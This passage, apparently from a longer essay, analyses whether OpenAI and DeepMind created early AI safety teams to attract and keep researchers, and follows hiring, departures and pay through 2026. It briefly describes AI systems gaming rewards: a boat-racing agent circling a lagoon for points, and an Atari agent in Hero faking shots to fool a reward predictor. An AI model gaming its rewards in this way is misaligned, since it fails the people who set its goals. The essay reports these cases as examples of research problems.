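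OpenAI's founders had good reasons to hire him that were unrelated to safety. At the Chinese company Baidu, he had helped lead the development of Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system that MIT Technology Review named one of the ten breakthrough technologies of 2016. If OpenAI let him study safety because he wouldn't have come otherwise, that was a recruiting decision. But Google had also let him study safety, so permission alone doesn't explain why he moved.

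Christiano's arrival is harder to date. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* credited OpenAI with a small part of his work, but Filan (2021) says he went there after finishing his PhD in 2017. He may have worked there part-time first. In a 2021 online question-and-answer session, *AMA*, Christiano said he had left mainly to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment, and had generally expected to return to it. He evidently judged employers by the alignment research he could do there, but his reasons for leaving don't show what had attracted him to OpenAI.

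### Those who came later

Achiam told the court in 2026 that he had started at OpenAI as an intern. Piedmont Exedra dates this to September 2017, and Lopatto and Field (2026) to that summer. Both trial reports say he became a full-time employee that December. He was hired to do safety research, but he described being drawn by the atmosphere. He said OpenAI felt like an extension of a university lab, and he appreciated that nobody had to "publish or perish". The biologists in Scott Stern's study might have said the same, and this atmosphere could have attracted a capabilities researcher just as easily.

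Irving's reasons for joining OpenAI are unknown, though he has explained why he later left the labs for a government institute. LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving* records that before he went to OpenAI, he co-led a Google Brain project on using neural networks to prove mathematical theorems. He was at OpenAI by May 2018, when he, Christiano and Amodei published a proposal for making AI systems safer by having them debate each other.

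Ziegler gave the fullest account of choosing an employer. He had become interested in AI safety through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and had begun a PhD at Stanford to study it. But he had no research plan of his own he believed in, and he took leave after two weeks. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) reports that he then spent about six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI, partly by reproducing results from well-known papers. He used a reading list that Achiam had compiled.

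Ziegler received offers from both OpenAI and MIRI, the nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. He chose OpenAI because its safety team's approach seemed the most promising and valuable to him. His choice is close to the best test of the recruiting view, a comparison of job offers, but both employers offered safety work and he didn't say what either would have paid. It shows only the undisputed point that a safety team could attract a safety researcher.

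By the time of that interview, published in November 2018, the team had about six members and expected a couple more. It had also advertised for a general software engineer, with no machine learning experience required, whose tasks would include building a website to collect people's judgements for training AI systems. These were the needs of a working research group, since a team that existed mainly to reassure job candidates would have had less use for an engineer to speed up its experiments.

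OpenAI's safety team was still small in July 2017, when its two members made up less than 4% of a staff of about 55. Amodei thought three or four people were doing technical safety work if he counted everyone, which would be about 5% to 7% of the staff.

Such a small team didn't need to attract many people to pay for itself. At OpenAI's standard starting salary of $175,000, two researchers would have cost $350,000 a year. Suppose computing and other expenses doubled that to $700,000. In the earlier hypothetical example, an extra hire was worth $600,000 a year more than their pay, so one would nearly have covered the cost. The recruiting view is therefore easier to defend for OpenAI's actual team than for a hypothetical one costing $2.0 million, although candidates could easily have overlooked a team of two.

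### DeepMind's founders took part

DeepMind's team began differently, because at least one person who worked on safety was already at the lab. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* lists Orseau, of Google DeepMind, as Leike's co-author on a prize-winning theoretical paper, when Leike had not yet joined the lab. This fits the view that safety researchers recruited each other, although it doesn't show that Orseau recommended Leike.

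Leike probably joined around the end of 2016. Filan (2023) says in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that Leike worked at DeepMind for four years before moving to OpenAI in early 2021. Business Insider reported the hiring of Leike, Krakovna and Ortega together. Krakovna wrote at the time that she had joined "DeepMind's AI safety group", so DeepMind already had such a group, even if it was tiny.

Leike described his application to DeepMind as a "somewhat atypical" case in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He said the safety team was "very small, so they were just building it up", and all three of DeepMind's founders interviewed him.

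It is unusual for all three founders of a company with around 400 staff to interview someone who has been a postdoc for six months, so DeepMind's founders seem to have cared who joined this team. That fits the conviction account well. Founders who wanted the team mainly to impress other scientists would also have wanted good people on it, but they could have left more of the interviewing to others. DeepMind's leaders were more closely involved in building a safety team than OpenAI's were, as far as the public record shows.

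Leike was interested in AGI safety long before he took his job. In the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said his interest began around 2012, when he was a master's student reading about what to do with his career. He then wrote his PhD thesis on AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal AGI. Nobody could ever run AIXI, because it considers every possible computer program that might explain what it observes. Leike chose theory because nobody yet knew what a real AGI would look like.

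Then DeepMind's Atari and Go systems convinced Leike that deep reinforcement learning, in which a large neural network learns by trial and error, "was going somewhere". There was little theory to explain why it worked, but researchers could build a system, see how it failed and try to fix it. Leike had gone to the Future of Humanity Institute expecting to do more theory, and once he changed his mind, he thought DeepMind was a better place for him. By 2019 he went further, saying that anyone working on alignment should want to be part of the project that builds AGI and "have impact while that happens".

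During her PhD in statistics, Victoria Krakovna became convinced that AI safety was important and co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Meeting AI researchers at its events drew her towards machine learning, and she joined DeepMind after graduating. In the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, she says DeepMind is a great place for safety work because watching AI become more capable helps safety research. Like many scientists in industry, she also enjoys not having to teach or apply for grants.

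Amodei, Leike and Krakovna all describe being attracted to a lab where other people were making AI more capable. This is the reverse of the recruiting view, in which safety work attracts capabilities researchers. Capabilities work would have given DeepMind and OpenAI an advantage over a university or charity in hiring safety researchers even if the labs' leaders had done nothing to court people who worried about AI.

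### A research agenda for sceptics

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came out in June 2016, just before Amodei moved to OpenAI. It describes five ways in which a machine-learning system might cause accidents:

- **Negative side effects.** A system achieves its goal but does damage that nobody told it to avoid.
- **Reward hacking.** It finds a way to score highly without doing what its designers wanted.
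- **Scalable supervision.** Its goal is too costly for people to check every time, so it has to learn from limited feedback.
- **Safe exploration.** It has to try new things in order to learn, and some of them may do irreversible harm.
- **Distributional shift.** It meets situations that differ from its training and makes confident mistakes.

Amodei later gave Wiblin an example of reward hacking from a boat-racing game in which players got points for hitting targets along the course. The AI system found a small lagoon full of targets, drove in circles there, and never finished the race. His example of distributional shift was a Google photo-captioning system trained on photos of mostly white people. It labelled a black person's photo of themselves as a gorilla, and gave no warning that the photo was unlike its training data.

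He said the paper grew out of dissatisfaction with existing writing about AGI safety, which seemed too abstract to act on, and with the many machine-learning researchers who thought the subject was about malevolent robots. He wanted to show that people could do experiments on current systems that might also help with much more powerful ones.

The paper could have made excellent recruiting material, since it offered safety problems to researchers who didn't want to talk about killer robots. But it can't have begun as recruiting material for OpenAI, because most of the work took place at Google Brain. Google also took credit for it in Google Research's review of 2016, *The Google Brain Team*, which presents it as a collaboration with researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. Google gained a well-known safety paper without having a dedicated AGI safety team, then lost the paper's co-lead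 author to OpenAI within weeks.

At OpenAI, Amodei was using *Concrete Problems* and the paper on human preferences to persuade people who already worked there. He told Wiblin that most of his colleagues thought safety was at least worth thinking about, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on it yet. The papers convinced some of them, but others replied that the work was ordinary machine learning and didn't see what it had to do with AGI.

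Their doubts are a problem for the recruiting view. A scientist who thinks it is too early for safety research has little reason to accept lower pay so that a colleague can do it. She might still see the team as a sign that the lab is thoughtful, as some workers in Burbano's study did with a company's charity programme. But if the founders had hired Amodei mainly to please researchers like her, he would have had to do less persuading.

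### The useful side of a backflip

The second paper, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, came from the backflip project and had more obvious technical value. Amodei pointed out that its method let researchers train systems on tasks whose goals were too complicated to write down as a formula, such as holding a good conversation or being an effective personal assistant. Neither was a product at OpenAI in 2017, but people could plausibly pay for both.

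The method also required fairly little human time. An Atari game might take about 10 million steps to learn, and people usually had to give feedback only a few thousand times, so they judged less than 0.1% of the steps. A lab could benefit from this even without customers, as long as it had a task that it couldn't otherwise train a system to do.

The researchers also learned how the method could fail. Leike told the Future of Life Institute about an Atari game called Hero, in which players get points for shooting spiders. The system learned to stand close to a spider, begin to fire and then turn away. The reward predictor gave it points as if the shot would hit, but the spider survived, so the system could repeat this indefinitely. The researchers solved the problem by having people keep giving feedback during training, so that they could correct the predictor's mistakes.

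By December 2019, Leike's group, one of three technical AGI safety teams at DeepMind, was using the approach to train systems to follow written instructions in 3D virtual environments. So the research was helping DeepMind with problems its other scientists might care about, even though Leike's group studied it for alignment. In the earlier calculation of when a safety team pays for itself, the value of the research was probably above zero for both labs well before OpenAI used the method in a product.

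Both labs used safety research to advertise jobs. The 80,000 Hours page for Amodei's interview included a note that OpenAI was hiring for safety and that readers should get in touch. Leike ended his 2019 interview by inviting engineers and scientists to apply to DeepMind. OpenAI also ended its announcement of *AI safety needs social scientists*, by Irving and Amanda Askell, with a job advert. But these adverts were for people to do safety research. To support the stronger version of the recruiting view, we would need to find a lab showing its safety papers to someone it wanted for other work.

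### Safety researchers who made AI more capable

Amodei gave OpenAI more than safety papers. According to his personal website, he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that became the basis of OpenAI's business, and co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, the family of methods that includes the backflip work. Patel, who interviewed Christiano for his podcast, credits Christiano with leading the invention of those methods.

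This overlap between safety and capabilities work began early. In 2017 Amodei was already working on transfer learning, which means getting a system to apply what it learned on one task to another. He had also worked on Universe, an OpenAI project that let AI systems play thousands of online games. He saw it partly as a way to study safety, because a researcher could train a system on one racing game and see how it misbehaved in another. But a system that handled a new game well would also be more capable.

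Amodei said that OpenAI didn't lower its machine learning standards for people who wanted to study safety. Leike thought safety and AI weren't really "two different things", because researchers used the same tools for both. So a lab that hired a safety researcher usually got someone who could also do capabilities work if its priorities changed.

Leike told Wiblin and Harris that plenty of companies wanted to "throw money at" anyone with a PhD in machine learning. Someone good enough for OpenAI's safety team could probably have used an offer from one of those companies to ask OpenAI for higher pay. This makes it less likely that safety researchers were especially cheap to hire, even though few employers wanted them for safety work.

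In *Why I joined AISI*, about his 2024 move to the UK's AI Safety Institute, Irving, who had worked on safety at both labs, wrote with some regret that technical safety work in labs improves safety but also "speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He thought the work was often still worth doing, but found the arguments for it "uneasy to live in day to day".

A lab could therefore gain from its safety researchers' own work, even if the safety team attracted no extra capabilities researchers. This helps explain why hiring Amodei made sense for OpenAI, but we know about GPT-3 only in hindsight. There is no public evidence that in 2016 OpenAI's founders expected a safety researcher to lead their most important capabilities project.

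### Few specialists, many sympathisers

Very few people could have staffed a safety team. The nine people in the table, the two papers' other authors and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute total 17. That leaves out other researchers at his institute, at MIRI and in the computer scientist Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, as well as students like Ziegler who hadn't yet entered the field. A reasonable guess is that between 20 and 100 people in the world had both the interest and the ability in 2016 or 2017. For comparison, Element AI estimated that just under 10,000 people could do serious AI research in 2017.

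Amodei and Leike described the shortage a little differently. Amodei thought plenty of people were passionate about safety, but strong machine-learning talent was the limiting factor. Leike said too few people had both the necessary background and excitement about safety. They probably meant much the same thing, since people with only one of the two were much easier to find. Leike thought money was a far smaller problem than finding people.

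The stronger version of the recruiting view depends on a larger group, the capabilities researchers who would prefer a lab with a safety team. The best evidence about their opinions is the 2016 survey that produced the 2061 forecast, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Katja Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 machine-learning researchers, and 352 (about 21.5%) replied.

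Of those who answered the question on safety research, 48% wanted society to give it a higher priority than it had at the time, and only 12% wanted a lower one. So most of the field didn't find safety teams ridiculous, even if Shane Legg's job applicants had some years earlier. A safety team is therefore less likely to have driven many scientists away.

The survey asked about society's priorities, so it doesn't show that almost half of machine-learning researchers would have chosen an employer for its safety team. Someone can want the government to spend more on hospitals without wanting to work at one or caring whether her employer has a nurse. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing, whereas Burbano asked workers to name a wage that could decide whether they got the job.

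The question was also broad, covering both research on making machine-learning systems easier to understand and research on long-term risks from AI. A scientist worried about unreliable medical software could have asked for more safety research while thinking that AGI was nonsense. And nearly four in five of the people contacted didn't reply. If those who cared about the future of AI were more likely to answer, the true level of support was lower.

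DeepMind struggled to fill a handful of safety jobs at a time when almost half of the survey respondents wanted more safety research, which shows how wide the gap was between approving of this research and working on it. For the recruiting view to hold, though, capabilities researchers would only have had to prefer one lab to another, which is a much smaller step than changing fields.

It doesn't require many such people either. If only one in a thousand of the 10,000 researchers in Element AI's estimate would have chosen a lab because of its safety team, that would be ten people, and two were enough in the earlier invented example. A survey this small can't show whether those ten existed.

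### The engineer who wanted a better bandwagon

Among those who have explained why they joined, Catherine Olsson is the closest case. She joined OpenAI as a software engineer, not on the safety team, after three unhappy years in a neuroscience PhD. She told Wiblin and Harris that deep learning was on the rise and she wanted to join the bandwagon for "ordinary reasons of career prestige and high pay". Many of her friends were also concerned about the long-term effects of AI, and if she was going to work in the field, she preferred a place that had AI's benefits to humanity "top of mind".

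This shows a real preference for a responsible employer in someone the lab hired for ordinary engineering work. But she didn't mention the safety team, and what she described could have come just as easily from OpenAI's nonprofit mission. She was also leaving a PhD, so she wasn't giving up a large salary. The example of the friends suggests that concern about AI could influence someone's choice of job even if she didn't fully share it.

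Her interest in the long term grew after she arrived. She was struck by how few people anywhere were thinking seriously about it, and decided to keep it in mind for her career. Her case makes it harder to interpret Amodei's 2017 statement that a significant fraction of OpenAI's staff were interested in safety work or at least supportive of it, because some may have chosen the lab for that reason and others may have developed that view only after they began working near him and Christiano.

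Olsson would probably have taken the job at OpenAI even if it had employed no safety researchers. She had expected to do data science at a company she didn't care about. Then she wrote to Greg Brockman, whom she knew slightly from MIT, to ask if he had any jobs, and he happened to be hiring software engineers.

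## Whether safety work helped labs keep their researchers

Some OpenAI researchers have resigned because they thought the lab was neglecting safety. Nearly all of them had worked on safety, and they left in the 2020s, when OpenAI was a very different organisation. No capabilities researcher is known to have stayed at OpenAI or DeepMind between 2016 and 2018 because of a safety team, though there are signs that OpenAI's leaders cared what their safety researchers thought.

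### The cryptocurrency plan

One sign is how Altman handled the safety team's worries about the initial coin offering (ICO) that OpenAI considered in January 2018. In a 21 January email to Musk, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he said the team was concerned about "possible unintended effects in the future". He planned to consult the whole staff in confidence the next day because he thought it was "really important we get buy-in", and Musk agreed.

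Altman didn't always want the staff involved. Four months earlier, during negotiations over a for-profit company, he had complained that Brockman and Sutskever were telling the team too much and distracting it. He didn't say why the ICO was different, or that anyone had threatened to resign over it. But OpenAI had only about 50 people and was already losing some over pay, so he had good reason to avoid upsetting the rest.

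Musk rejected the ICO on 31 January because he feared for OpenAI's credibility. Brockman replied that night that Musk's position "matches the evolution of our own thinking", and that Altman was already working on a way to raise money without a public offering. If Brockman's account was true, OpenAI's leaders had begun to turn against the plan before Musk refused, perhaps because of what their staff had told them. But Musk had just threatened to reduce his involvement to almost nothing, so Brockman also had a reason to claim he had agreed all along.

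By 25 March, Shivon Zilis had told Musk that OpenAI had dropped the ICO. The safety team may have helped stop it, but no one in the released emails gives the team's objections as the reason.

### Musk's last staff meeting

OpenAI could have lost some of its engineers when Musk left in February 2018, because he expected to recruit people for Tesla who might otherwise work at OpenAI. About 50 or 60 people, almost the entire lab, attended the meeting where he clashed with Joshua Achiam, according to Piedmont Exedra. Several of the safety staff also challenged him, asking what would happen if he started a race to build AGI.

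Musk testified that he hadn't called Achiam or anyone else a jackass, though he said he might have said something friendly like "don't be a jackass" (Lopatto, 2026). The inscription on Achiam's trophy, about being "a jackass for safety", fits either version, but the trophy shows that some of his colleagues admired him for speaking up. The American Bazaar reports that David Luan and Dario Amodei presented it together.

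If concern for safety helped to keep people at OpenAI, Musk should have found it hard to hire people from that meeting. There is no public record of how many he approached or how many accepted. Andrej Karpathy had already moved to Tesla the year before. Achiam stayed at OpenAI for more than eight years after the meeting, but he had been hired to do safety research, so we can infer little from his case about why others stayed or left.

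In April, Altman sent Musk a draft of the charter that OpenAI was about to publish. It committed the lab to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to help that project instead. This would have addressed much of the staff's worry about a race. But Brockman had already told Musk in January that OpenAI wouldn't destroy the world to win a race, so the leaders may have decided on the commitment without pressure from staff.

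### An effect too small to see

When OpenAI's leaders discussed how to keep staff, they usually talked about money. In March 2019, Altman sent Musk a draft announcement of OpenAI's new company with capped returns. According to the draft, OpenAI expected to need many billions of dollars, partly for "attracting and retaining talented people", and the new structure would let it offer employees "startup-like equity". OpenAI had around 100 people by then, and safety was one of its three main areas, alongside capabilities and policy, but the draft didn't mention safety as a reason for anyone to stay.

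A safety team could still have helped OpenAI keep people without its leaders noticing. By the earlier estimate, a team of two cost $700,000 a year. If a good researcher is worth $600,000 to a lab beyond their pay, a figure invented for this example, the team would cover its cost by preventing about 1.2 departures a year. In a lab with 50 researchers, 15% of whom normally left each year, departures would need to fall from 7.5 to about 6.3.

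Nobody could have spotted a change that small. Among 50 researchers, the number of departures would typically vary by two or three from year to year by chance alone. So even a complete list of everyone who left OpenAI between 2016 and 2018 might not show whether the safety team retained enough staff to justify its cost. Knowing why each person left, and what nearly made the others leave, would help more.

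### Why scarce staff have influence

Researchers can influence an employer without resigning. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, uses the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit (leaving) and voice (staying and trying to change things). The two are connected because managers listen more carefully to people they need to keep.

Belfield, who worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argues that AI researchers had strong bargaining power because a lab would suffer much more than they would if the two sides failed to agree. Labs couldn't run without highly skilled people, who were scarce, while researchers could easily find another well-paid job. Researchers had also shown that they were willing to act together. Their main weaknesses were that few belonged to a union and that non-disclosure agreements often stopped them from explaining in public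 why they had left.

His best example comes from Google, DeepMind's parent company. In March 2018 the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, an AI project for the US Department of Defense. In April, about 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published principles for its work on AI.

Belfield opens his paper by quoting Demis Hassabis, who in May 2019 advised AI researchers to "vote with their feet" and avoid companies whose work they disagreed with. "There aren't enough researchers to go around," he said, which gave each of them a lot of power. DeepMind's emails about hiring are not public, so this is unusually useful evidence of how one of its founders saw the job market. He evidently believed that scientists might choose an employer on ethical grounds, and that a lab would have to take notice. But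 he was speaking in public, several years after DeepMind formed its safety team, and he didn't mention the team.

It isn't clear how far any of this applies to concerns about AGI. The Google employees objected to a military contract, and they got what they wanted without a safety team. Belfield also cites a small survey of British tech workers, in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. They could have been worried about anything from biased software to weapons. A lab that wanted to keep them might have done better to turn down certain customers than to pay for alignment research.

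In September 2017, OpenAI founders Sutskever and Brockman rejected their co-founder Musk's suggestion that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They wrote that once OpenAI was on track to build AGI, the company would be "much more important than any individual". If they were right, researchers would have had the most influence in a lab's early years, when it had little besides its staff.

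Belfield expected the supply of AI researchers to grow but couldn't tell whether demand would grow faster. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) cites some evidence that large AI companies have since taken on more military work with less resistance from their employees.

### The group that founded Anthropic

In 2020 and 2021, OpenAI lost some of the people who had done most to make its systems capable. Fortune (2026) describes Anthropic's founders as seven former OpenAI leaders. The best known are Dario Amodei, who had started OpenAI's safety team with Paul Christiano, and his sister Daniela.

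Amodei explained the group's reasons to Fortune (2023). He said that after making GPT-2 and GPT-3, they believed two things more strongly than most of their colleagues did. One was that models would keep improving, almost without limit, if trained with more computing power. The other was that "you needed something in addition to just scaling the models up", namely alignment or safety, because adding computing power would not determine what a model's values should be.

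The capabilities researchers who left were largely the same people as the safety researchers who left. This is a problem for the recruiting view, which depends on telling the two groups apart. Amodei belonged to both groups, and he took other senior people with him when he left.

Amodei's departure also shows that a safety team wasn't enough to keep people who cared about safety. OpenAI had had one for at least four years, and he had helped build it. The group that left presumably wanted safety to have more influence over the whole organisation than a team within OpenAI could give it.

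Anthropic's founders may also have had other motives. Founders get control of a company and a large share of it, and by 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The first of the two beliefs Amodei described has little to do with caution and is also a reason to build bigger models. He had a strong incentive to emphasise the second because he was speaking as the head of a company that presents itself as the safer choice.

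OpenAI kept hiring safety researchers after the group left. Jan Leike moved there from DeepMind in early 2021, about the time Anthropic was starting.

### The resignations of 2024

Leike later led OpenAI's superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever. Their job was to find ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power. Both men resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the team began, and OpenAI disbanded the team almost immediately afterward.

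When Leike left OpenAI, he complained publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Salib 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). Within weeks he joined Anthropic to do nearly the same job.

Sutskever's reasons for leaving are much less clear. Salib, a law professor, links the two resignations but doesn't quote any similar complaint from Sutskever. Sutskever had also taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November, so he would have found it difficult to keep working for Altman whatever he thought about safety.

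Salib makes a good argument that Leike and Sutskever gave up a lot by leaving OpenAI. It had the most advanced AI systems, so it was arguably the best place to study how to make them safe. Both men were outstanding AI scientists and could have moved to capabilities work there if they had only wanted good jobs. Leike had helped invent the method that made language models useful for conversation. Salib concludes that they must have lost confidence in the company.

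Others left over the following months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI until April, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He thought those who left were "sort of individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products, though he admitted he couldn't speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI.

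If Kokotajlo's count was right, OpenAI lost nearly half of this group in a few months. That strongly suggests that safety researchers leave when they think a lab has stopped supporting their work. The stronger version of the recruiting view depends on whether capabilities researchers left too, and the evidence on that is mixed.

John Schulman could count as either a capabilities researcher or a safety researcher who left, depending on which part of his career you look at. He was one of the founding scientists whose pay Brockman had discussed with Musk in 2016, and he was clearly a capabilities researcher at the time. Fortune (2024) reports that he stayed for almost nine years and was instrumental in launching ChatGPT. But when he left in August 2024, Goldman listed him among the people who had been working on AGI safety.

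Brockman went on leave that same month, but he described it as his first chance to relax since co-founding OpenAI, and he later returned. Some people on social media blamed Altman for the departures. A researcher who distrusted Altman might have left even if the superalignment team had received all the computing power OpenAI had promised it.

The test is also weaker because the superalignment team's leaders resigned before OpenAI closed the team. If OpenAI had closed it while they wanted to stay, and capabilities researchers had then resigned, we could reasonably blame the closure. We would also need to know how many capabilities researchers normally left OpenAI in a few months, and whether more of them left after May.

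Researchers' public explanations for leaving are an unreliable guide to why they left. OpenAI made employees sign strict agreements not to criticise it after they left, so some may have resigned over safety without saying so. Others may have mentioned safety because it sounded better than a disagreement with a manager.

### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei thinks one company's safety work can improve the rest of the industry, and he hopes others will follow Anthropic's example. Fortune (2025) reports his case for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to build safer systems, rather than a "race to the bottom", in which they compete to release products as quickly as possible. He says Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules linking safety precautions to how capable its models are. Anthropic also publishes its safety research, including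 work on how models function internally.

Competition for staff could lead companies to copy Anthropic, as in the earlier example of five labs bidding for the same twelve researchers. But they might also copy it to reassure customers or governments, so publishing a scaling policy doesn't by itself show that a rival was worried about recruitment.

Amodei also benefits if people believe his argument, whether or not it is true, because it is a good recruiting pitch. A researcher who is uneasy about helping to build powerful AI may feel better about joining Anthropic if she thinks its example will make every other lab safer.

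Leike's move gives the argument some support. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took it as a sign that a company's safety record might become increasingly important in hiring. She suggested that engineers outside safety might also start to choose employers by their safety records, but her example was a safety researcher taking another safety job.

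OpenAI's response fits the argument less well. If losing safety researchers to Anthropic had put it under serious pressure, we would expect it to have rebuilt the superalignment team and provided the promised computing power. Instead, it let some of the remaining researchers continue similar projects on other teams, set up a safety and security committee, and later appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. These steps may have been useful, but they probably used much less than a fifth of its computing power.

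Setting an example by holding back is harder still. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of its Claude model by about six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it wasn't sure how safe the technology was or whether it wanted to be the company to "kick off a race". Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting, which makes the delay better evidence of sincerity than a published policy. But the delay didn't prevent a race, which began after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

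### Departures and pay in 2026

OpenAI lost several more senior safety staff in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year. Achiam also left.

Senior people were also leaving other parts of OpenAI, so the safety departures may not have been a repeat of 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer both left that August, and that Fidji Simo, who ran the deployment of OpenAI's products, had stepped back in July because of her health. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, a time when companies often change their leaders. No one can say that safety caused the safety departures without first comparing them with these others.

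Achiam's case shows how difficult that is. OpenAI broke up his mission alignment team in early 2026 and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which is broader than technical safety research. Achiam then became chief futurist and left about five months later. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, says he told colleagues that no single incident had led him to leave and that he planned to work on safe AI outside the major labs.

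He could also afford to leave. Lopatto reports that he had sold more than $10 million of OpenAI shares and still owned millions more. Researchers can stay at a company for years waiting to sell their shares, then have enough money to resign easily, so when a wealthy researcher leaves may depend as much on when they can sell as on what they think of the lab.

Pay has risen so much that a modest preference for a safer lab could now save that lab a lot of money. In May 2024, Lazzaro wrote that experienced AI researchers had reportedly received packages of up to $10 million. If a researcher with an offer that large accepted 20% less to work at a lab she trusted, as the biologists Scott Stern studied did for scientific freedom, the lab would save $2 million. That would pay for the entire safety team in the earlier hypothetical example. Nobody has shown that researchers at this level accept such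 discounts, and higher pay could make them less willing to, because giving up $2 million is a much bigger sacrifice than giving up $50,000.

### What had changed since 2016

These later departures are weak evidence about why labs created safety teams. OpenAI's safety team had two members in July 2017, while about 30 people worked on AGI safety there in early 2024. A group of 30 can embarrass a company by leaving, and each member who leaves has more colleagues who might follow. A lab in 2016 had far fewer safety researchers to lose, though each would have been harder to replace.

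Safety research had also become useful for products. Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers had developed some of the best ways to stop existing chatbots from producing racist language or helping people make biological weapons. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to keep these researchers in 2024 that it lacked in 2016, whether or not their presence reassured anyone else.

People inside the labs also had more reason to take AGI seriously. Kokotajlo believed OpenAI was "fairly close" to building it, whereas the typical researcher surveyed in 2016 thought it was decades away. Someone who expects AGI within a few years is much more likely to resign over a lab's safety record than someone who expects it in several decades.

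By 2024, researchers also had more employers to choose from. A scientist who disliked OpenAI's approach to safety in 2016 could apply to DeepMind, which OpenAI's founders distrusted, or return to a university, where far fewer colleagues were building advanced systems. When Leike resigned from OpenAI in protest in May 2024, he began working on much the same problems at Anthropic that same month.

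## What a recruiting motive means for explanations based on demand

If OpenAI and DeepMind paid for safety research mainly because it helped them hire, the product-demand account would be wrong about how the teams began, because no customer needed the research. But someone who thinks business explains safety research could reply that hiring is a business reason too. Whether this reply works depends on what "demand" means.

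### From bread to safety teams

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Alfred Marshall explained derived demand with the example of bread. People want bread for its own sake, but they want flour mills and ovens only because these help make it. Similarly, demand for houses creates demand for plasterers.

On the recruiting view, a lab's demand for safety research works the same way. The lab needs scarce researchers to build more capable AI, and it pays for a safety team because some of those researchers value one.

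Marshall also worked out how much a buyer will pay for an input. The most a builder can offer plasterers is the price of the house minus the cost of everything else. Suppose a safety team brings a lab two researchers, each worth $1 million a year to the lab and paid $400,000. If the team has no other benefits, the lab should pay up to $1.2 million a year for it. If rivals then push each researcher's pay up to $700,000, the limit falls to $600,000.

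Fiercer competition for scientists can make a safety team less worthwhile to a lab, unless the scientists have also become more valuable or the team makes other staff willing to accept lower pay. Increased competition around 2016 therefore may not be enough to explain why the labs set up teams.

According to Marshall, a shortage raises the price of an input most when the input has no good substitute, buyers will pay almost anything for the final product, the input is a small part of the total cost, and suppliers of the other inputs will accept much less when demand falls. Top AI scientists fit the first two conditions fairly well. OpenAI's leaders thought progress depended on them, and Musk wanted to raise offers to avoid losing to DeepMind. But the scientists weren't a small part of the cost, since OpenAI spent about three times as much on pay and benefits in 2016 as on cloud computing.

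A safety team was a cheap way to appeal to scientists, but labs had many others. They could also offer higher pay, freedom to publish or famous colleagues, and OpenAI offered all of these. So even if recruiting created a demand for safety research, that demand was probably fragile, because a lab that found a cheaper way to appeal to scientists could have closed its safety team without losing many of them.

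Marshall's chain of derived demand ends with someone who wants to eat bread. OpenAI had no customers in 2016, so its chain ended with donors. The most important was Musk, who funded the lab partly because he feared what Google might do with AGI. So even if OpenAI's demand for safety research was derived, it may have come from a donor's worry about AI. DeepMind's chain ended with Google, which had customers and large profits, so a commercial explanation is more natural there.

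### Three claims about demand

People who say that demand drove safety research could mean at least three things.

| Claim | What would count against it | How it fits the early teams |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' needs drove safety research | A lab pays for the research before it has, or plans, a product that needs it | Poorly at OpenAI, less clear at DeepMind |
| Labs paid for safety research as an input to their business, and hiring counts | A lab keeps its team even though the team attracts nobody and the research has no use | Possible, but unproven |
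| Labs paid for safety research because it benefited them in some way | Almost nothing | Fits whatever happened |

The claim about customers is the easiest to disprove, so it is the most informative to test. OpenAI's timeline is strong evidence against it, because the lab had a safety team at least three years before it sold anything.

The claim about business inputs is harder to test, but it could still turn out to be false. If DeepMind's private emails showed that its founders expected the safety team to put candidates off and created it anyway, that would be strong evidence that they didn't see it as a way to hire. Shane Legg's habit of raising AGI's dangers with applicants who thought the subject was absurd is already weak evidence for this.

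It is very hard to imagine evidence against the claim that safety research benefited the labs in some way. Even if a team was expensive, drove away scientists and discovered nothing useful, someone could still say that the founders benefited from a clear conscience. A founder's sincere fear of AI would then count as a kind of demand, and the claim would no longer be an alternative to the conviction account.

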